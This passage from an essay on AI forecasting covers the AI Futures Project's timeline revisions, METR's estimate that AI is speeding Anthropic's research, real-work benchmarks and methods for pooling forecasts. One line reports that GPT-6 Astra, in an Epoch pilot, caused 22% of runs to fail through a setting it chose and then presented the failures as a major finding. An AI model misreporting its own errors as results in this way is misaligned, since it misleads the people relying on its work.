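At his median of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives May 2028. At three and a half months per doubling, it takes 15, which gives November 2027. The full model also tracks compute and staff. Its median uplift at the milestone is 32, which would add three and a half months to the slower case.

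The answer depends at least as much on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The table shows how long it would take to reach an uplift of 20 from three starting values.

| Uplift today | Doublings needed | At 5 months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 4.25 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

All three starting values have some support. METR's controlled study of developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) says this is probably a lower bound. Some developers refused to take part, and those who joined held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The second round of the study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put off some participants. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2, partly because Ryan Greenblatt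 of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone was presumably higher.

The doubling time also came from Anthropic's surveys. The average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The second survey came after Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Employees probably overestimate their own uplift, but as Kokotajlo argued, this bias would not affect the doubling time unless it had been growing. He still chose a longer doubling time out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

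A survey from outside the company points to slower growth. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so uplift minus one doubled about every seven months. At that rate, Kokotajlo's 4.25 doublings would take 29 months, until early 2029. Respondents forecast only 2.5 times for March 2027, and at that pace the milestone would be more than seven years away. Value is a stricter measure than speed, though, and their median estimate for speed was already 3 times.

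For the revenue anchor, the group fits a curve to the leading company's annualised revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising about 15 points a year. The group expects slower growth soon and uses a median of between five- and sevenfold a year. One reason to expect a slowdown, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that much of the recent growth came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The revenue level taken to mark the arrival of an Automated Coder is another guess. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in that figure moves the date by about 15 months.

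Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the anchors all use the same projections of compute and staff, and the same person chose the settings for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own figures. These methods could all be wrong together, like Wright's law and Moore's law, which usually missed in the same direction.

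### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The August forecasts needed a better measurement of how much AI speeds up research, and METR provided one in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

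METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The best public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

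Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case 1.4 is too low for Anthropic. The choice of models also matters within Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

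METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but had substantial doubts about that figure too. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

A doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from training compute, which AI coding tools do not increase. If algorithms had supplied half of the old rate of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they had supplied two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter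 equally, doubling or tripling its pace with the same compute takes between 4 and 9 times as much labour. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra's final guess is that AI multiplies researchers' labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

Cotra's estimate also bears on an earlier dispute. Anthropic had said that its overall progress would double only if AI gave its staff roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a labour speed-up that large, about 40-fold, would do far more than double progress. If Anthropic has doubled its pace with a roughly tenfold uplift, Redwood was right.

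The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when AI plausibly causes progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet that threshold, and Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

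### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They converted METR's numbers into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. That figure follows if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

The group had not expected this. In August, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November. The result also put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Nine months earlier, the group had judged the same quantity to be the furthest behind the scenario's predictions.

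All the authors now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

| Published | Event forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
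| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The event in the last row is harder than those above it, so the change since April is larger than the dates alone suggest.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

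| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

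The group got the earliest date in the table by taking the thousands of simulated futures behind its August forecast, discarding those in which AI was not speeding progress up by about 1.7 in November 2026, and finding the median of the rest. This is a standard way to update a model, but it treats the 1.7 as known. METR would not have been surprised by total progress of 1.3 times the old rate, and if AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its speed-up is only 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. The model gave the measured value less than a 4% chance, so the measurement may be off as well as the model. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later.

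The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would undo the main conclusion. They could not determine why their model had been wrong. The biggest reason for the later dates in December 2025 was the expectation that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, the earlier 2025 model was closer on that point, even though its higher figures came partly from a bug and from overlooking diminishing returns. After correcting these mistakes, the authors' estimate was further from what METR later measured.

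Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. For months he had read the AI companies' statements as evidence of fast progress, so he learned little from the report, and he worries that people who had ignored those statements are now overreacting.

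All of these dates are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, as the group's forecasts have been since August. In November the group called for an industry-wide pause or at least a slower pace. If governments or companies did slow development, a missed date would not show that the forecast was wrong, just as the budget cuts of the 1980s left ERDA's date for a fusion reactor untested.

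A variant of the November model shows how much its forecast still depends on judgement. In the original model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which developers can test and train for. The second is judging whether a better score means anything useful, which is slow to check and easy to game. If the second skill improves by half a standard deviation a year instead of three, AI that outperforms top human experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Nobody has measured that rate. The closest evidence is probably METR's handful of tasks that software cannot score. Kinniment and colleagues found clear improvement on these within a year,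 but no result was good enough to use.

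## What the cases share and how to weigh forecasts that disagree

The AI Futures Project's forecasts were wrong mainly about how much AI helps AI researchers. The table lists that error alongside those in the other seven cases.

| Case | What people forecast | Kind of forecast | Step that failed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | A machine beating the best human players | Both | Requirement (chess), date of a milestone (Go), link from milestone to effect (general intelligence) | Chess too early, Go too late |
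| Energy technologies | A fusion reactor by 1998, fusion ignition by 2012, battery prices | Both | Supply of inputs (reactor), requirement (ignition), date of a milestone (batteries) | Fusion too early, batteries too late |
| Computing power of the brain | Human-level or transformative AI | Input-based | Requirement (Good, Moravec), efficiency (Cotra) | Good and Moravec too early, Cotra probably too late |
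| Research effort | AGI, 8% likely by 2036 | Input-based | Supply of inputs (training cost) | Input too low, date still open |
| Expert surveys | Dates for 39 tasks | Milestone-based | Date of a milestone | Mathematics decades too late |
| Benchmark trends | A 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Milestone-based | Date of a milestone | Too late |
| Forecasting contests | Scores, spending and revenue | Both | Supply of inputs | Too low |
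| AI 2027 | Full automation of coding | Both | Efficiency (AI's help with research) | Scenario too early so far, first revision probably too late |

Most AI forecasters since 2020 knew roughly where the field stood but underestimated how fast money and chips would grow and algorithms would improve. Errors in growth rates hurt their forecasts more than errors in starting levels, though forecasts on the AI Digest's revenue question had both.

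Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the supply of inputs. Governments never paid for the fusion programme of 1976 or for the Apollo-scale computer that Moravec wanted, while AI companies spent far more than almost anyone expected. In each case, the forecast date depended less on the technical reasoning than on a guess about how much someone would spend.

Chess and laser fusion are the only cases in which events have tested a requirement at all closely, and both needed more than the calculated amount. Deep Blue ran at about eleven times the speed calculated from the 1990 rule, and the fuel capsules at the National Ignition Facility reached at most half the necessary pressure. New methods reduced requirements in Go and with the reasoning models of 2024, but input-based forecasters rarely included a term for them. Nobody has tested a compute requirement for transformative AI,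 so it is the least certain number in any input-based forecast.

The cases don't justify moving every current forecast earlier, even though most of the misses before 1990 were too early and most of the recent ones are too late. People remember Simon and Newell because they were badly wrong, and Kurzweil because his date has not yet passed, so the remembered forecasts are not a representative sample. The AI cases since 2020 also share one cause, the unexpectedly fast growth of language models, so they amount to perhaps one or two independent tests.

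Choosing famous examples can change the verdict even within a single survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, reviews all 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and concludes that the AI researchers were about right overall, although the mathematics forecasts alone make them look like very poor forecasters.

### Erdil's rule for choosing a method

In his March 2025 essay, Erdil proposed that forecasters extend the trend for tasks AI already does with some competence. For tasks AI can't do at all, or does very badly, he proposed asking what resources those tasks take and whether developers have them. He thinks most of AI's future economic value lies in the second kind of task, so people who only extend trends will underestimate its effects by a wide margin.

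He takes the human brain as evidence that a system with the brain's compute, as much data as a person takes in while growing up, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's could learn any cognitive task that people can do. The algorithm can't be very large, because the genome that specifies it holds less than 100 megabytes. For most tasks, developers already have enough compute and data and lack only the algorithm.

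He gives examples of people who were misled by looking only at the AI systems of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned tasks without anyone writing rules for them. The next popular view, from the book *Prediction Machines*, was that AI is a source of cheap prediction. This described the systems of the mid-2010s well but the chatbots that followed badly.

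The advice about trends holds up. Thompson's measurements gave a better date for computer chess than people's intuitions had, solar prices kept falling roughly as the curves implied, and METR's time horizons have stayed on an exponential, though a steeper one than Cotra expected.

Reasoning from resources has a more mixed record. It did well at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do different tasks. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be more exposed to AI than it looked, because human brains are much less efficient at it than at seeing and moving. AI has since done research mathematics but still can't wire a house, the reverse of the order that the 2023 survey respondents expected.

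Resource-based forecasting has done poorly at predicting dates. Good's range for an intelligent machine ended in 2003, and Moravec's supercomputer date passed in 2010. Erdil's figure, at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, comes from a range so wide that almost any outcome would be consistent with it. Resource estimates seem better at showing which developments are possible, and in roughly what order, than at showing when they will happen.

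Forecasters also can't easily tell which of his two situations they are in. In late 2024, solving a famous open problem in mathematics looked like something AI could not do at all. But OpenAI's o3 had just set a far higher record on FrontierMath, and someone watching that benchmark could have called such a solution a distant point on an existing trend. Todd was watching it and still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

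### From milestones to real work

When Erdil wrote, there was no good benchmark for remote work. He predicted that AI would score so badly on one that extrapolating the results linearly might put a perfect score decades or centuries away. Seven months later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on Upwork, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

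A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Erdil was right about straight-line extrapolation. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised the record to 4.17%, and a straight line through the first two records reaches 90% around 2040. Extrapolating the odds of passing works better, though it would still have been too slow early on. From October 2025 to November 2026 the odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold rise would bring the score to about 95% near the end of 2027.

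Part of that rise came from the testing set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the mid-2026 round, in which each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work until it improved. Fable 5 scored 15.8% with a budget of up to $150 a project, three quarters of the median freelancer's fee. A trend that mixes better models with more generous testing will overstate how fast the models alone are improving, although employers who use AI will also give it better tools.

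The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, which it had calibrated on older models. The AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while the human judges had passed it on 6.25%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but made progress look much steeper than it was, partly because it often failed to open the files and inspect them properly.

On these projects, AI did not succeed less often as the human working time rose. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon measure depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, which seems to be true of software but not of remote work in general. A forecaster who says that transformative AI needs a one-month horizon is therefore applying a scale based on software tasks to every kind of work.

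Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models had one attempt each at eleven tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet.

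Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a major finding about the models being tested. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

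Within a month, Fable 5.2 succeeded on two fifths of the freelance projects and failed as an Epoch employee. I don't think these results conflict. A freelance project comes with a complete brief and the necessary files, while an employee has to find the context and judge what matters. The index also excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client and work whose results take time to show, so even a score of 100% would leave out a large part of the jobs in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

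Real work also has to meet a threshold before it is useful. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a client will reject it if any one is missing, and a model meets each independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, the model completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 97%, 74%. Capability can therefore climb steadily for years with little economic effect, and then the effect can arrive quickly. Hong and colleagues have already seen this with one task. They dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

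### Finding where two forecasts part

Suppose an input-based forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance by the end of 2030 and a milestone-based forecaster gives it 60%. Anyone averaging the two should first check that both forecasts are about the same event. If the input-based forecaster means economic effects, but the milestone-based forecaster means a laboratory demonstration and expects economic effects two years later, then the comparable figure is the milestone-based forecaster's probability of a demonstration by the end of 2028. If that probability is 35%, the two hardly disagree.

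If the gap survives, it helps to put both forecasts into the same units. For example, an input-based forecaster might think the target needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute, while a milestone-based forecaster thinks it needs six more doublings of the time horizon. If each order of magnitude brings about three doublings, six doublings equal about two orders of magnitude. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the input-based forecaster expects the target in four years and the milestone-based forecaster in two. They agree about the pace but differ a hundredfold about the requirement, so more data on chip sales won't settle the argument, though tests like Epoch's might. If they had agreed on the requirement and disagreed on growth, a few months of spending data could have shown whose forecast was closer.

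Some forecasts disagree because they use different units. Meta reported that its training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 38–43% of its chips' peak speed, so a forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time will count more than twice as much compute as one who counts the operations performed.

For forecasts of a year or so, the measured trend deserves most of the weight. Contest forecasters who departed from recent trends mostly did so in the wrong direction, and a year is too short for most limits on inputs to matter. Over longer periods, those limits become more important than the trend. If Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure kept growing fourfold a year, in four years it would exceed $10 trillion a year, about a third of US output. Growth has to slow before then, so anyone who extends a capability trend past 2029 assumes either that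 the slowdown won't matter or that something will make up for it.

Even a rough adjustment can be useful. For example, a trend with four-month doublings reaches a target nine doublings away at the end of 2029. If the growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, halves at the end of 2028, the first six doublings arrive on time. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, the last three then take eight months each, which moves the date to the end of 2030. AI that does more of the research would make the date earlier again, but METR's evidence from Anthropic is only a first step toward estimating by how much.

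This kind of adjustment is a conditional forecast, which is easy to misread as a claim about cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election in which a bad economy may cause a party to win and then persist after the vote, even if the party did nothing to worsen it. Similarly, transformative AI by 2030 is unlikely if investment collapses, partly because investors would probably be reacting to disappointing AI. The conditional probability is the right one for adding up scenarios, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know how much a funding cut would delay the technology.

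Using AI forecasters does not yet avoid the difficulty. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Agreement between the two forecasts also needs discounting if they share data. When two estimates have errors of typical size s and correlation ρ, their average has an error of

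s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts cuts the error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. An input-based and a milestone-based forecast that both rely on the same projection of OpenAI's compute, or on METR's chart, are probably closer to the correlated case, as Wright's law and Moore's law were.

### Combining the numbers

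Linear pooling is the simplest way to combine the forecasts that remain. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

With equal weights, an input-based forecast of 30% and a milestone-based forecast of 60% average to 45%. The weights can also depend on past scores. A common rule makes each weight proportional to one over the forecaster's Brier score. If the milestone-based forecaster scored 0.10 on earlier AI questions and the input-based one scored 0.20, the milestone-based forecast gets two thirds of the weight and the average rises to 50%.

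A method closer to probability theory multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose one earlier milestone came true, and the input-based forecaster had given it 20% and the milestone-based one 50%. Equal weights become 2 to 5, and the combined forecast rises from 45% to 51%. Ten such results would raise the ratio to about 9,500 to 1 and the forecast to 60%. That ratio would be far too confident if all ten results came from the same burst of progress in language models. I would count ten related benchmark results as one or two.

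We also should not weight forecasters by their scores on other subjects. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Scores on AI questions are more relevant, but so far they have been little help in judging forecasts of dates decades away, because people with short and long timelines predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well.

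The main alternative to linear pooling is to average the odds. The forecaster converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and converts back:

odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

| The two forecasts | Linear pooling | Averaging the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| 3.75% and 35% | 19.4% | 12.7% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |

The choice makes little difference for the 30% and 60% in the example, but a large one when one forecast is near zero. The middle row uses the superforecasters' direct forecast of transformative AI by 2070 and the forecast Cotra's model produced from their inputs.

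Research on other subjects mostly favours averaging odds rather than probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of the probabilities from different, well-calibrated forecasts is badly calibrated, because it is too close to the middle. If two people with different evidence each say 70%, their evidence together usually supports more than 70%. Satopää and colleagues (2014) combined the answers of over 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical events by averaging the logarithms of the odds and then pushing the average further from 50%. This beat several widely used methods.

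I doubt that pushing a combined forecast further from 50% would help with AI. It works when people hold separate pieces of evidence, and AI forecasters mostly look at the same charts. Squaring the odds on the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem would have lowered it to 0.3% a few months before the event.

Averaging the odds can also give probabilities for different periods that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives 30% to arrival by 2030, 30% to the 2030s and 40% to later or never, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Linear pooling gives 45%, 30% and 25%. Averaging the odds separately for each period gives 44.5%, 30% and 21.4%, which add up to only 96% and have to be rescaled.

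Whether to pool forecasts linearly, by taking a weighted average of the probabilities, or to average the odds depends on why the forecasters differ. If a forecaster thinks one of two accounts of the compute requirement is right but can't tell which, linear pooling is correct. If several people have made noisy estimates from the same account, averaging the odds makes more sense and stops one extreme answer from dominating. Input-based and milestone-based forecasts usually differ about what the target requires, so I would pool them linearly and publish the original forecasts of 30% and 60% beside the result.

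### One joint model instead of a pool

Some modellers would rather not pool the forecasts. They think input-based and milestone-based forecasts describe different links in a single causal chain, so they prefer to model the whole chain, which counts each piece of evidence once and keeps the assumptions consistent. The AI Futures Model takes this approach.

For example, suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. One forecaster, working from resource inputs, thinks transformative AI requires between two and ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's level, with every value equally likely. Another, working from capability trends, thinks it requires between zero and six. If both are right, it requires between two and six, which would take two to six years to reach.

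| Chance of reaching the requirement within | Input-based | Milestone-based | Linear pool | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 years | 25% | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| 6 years | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The joint model uses the information in both ranges. The pool gives a 17% chance of success within two years, which the input evidence rules out, and a 25% chance that success takes more than six years, which the capability evidence rules out.

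But the joint model is right only if both ranges are. If the input-based forecaster has misjudged the lower limit, the joint model gives no probability to something that may happen next year, while the pool still gives it some. Real joint models have less abrupt cutoffs but share this weakness. The AI Futures Model had given very little probability to the research speed-up that METR's evidence implied, and the group then considered the model's output alongside simpler extrapolations, which is close to pooling.

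A joint model is easiest to justify where people have measured the links, as with spending, chips and time horizons. For the compute requirement and the step from capability to economic effect, the structure itself is a guess, and a model can use only one guess at a time. A forecaster can run the same joint model separately with requirements based on the brain, on time horizons and on real work such as the Remote Labor Index, then pool the answers linearly. Because the runs share their compute projections, agreement among them shows only that the choice of requirement matters less than expected.
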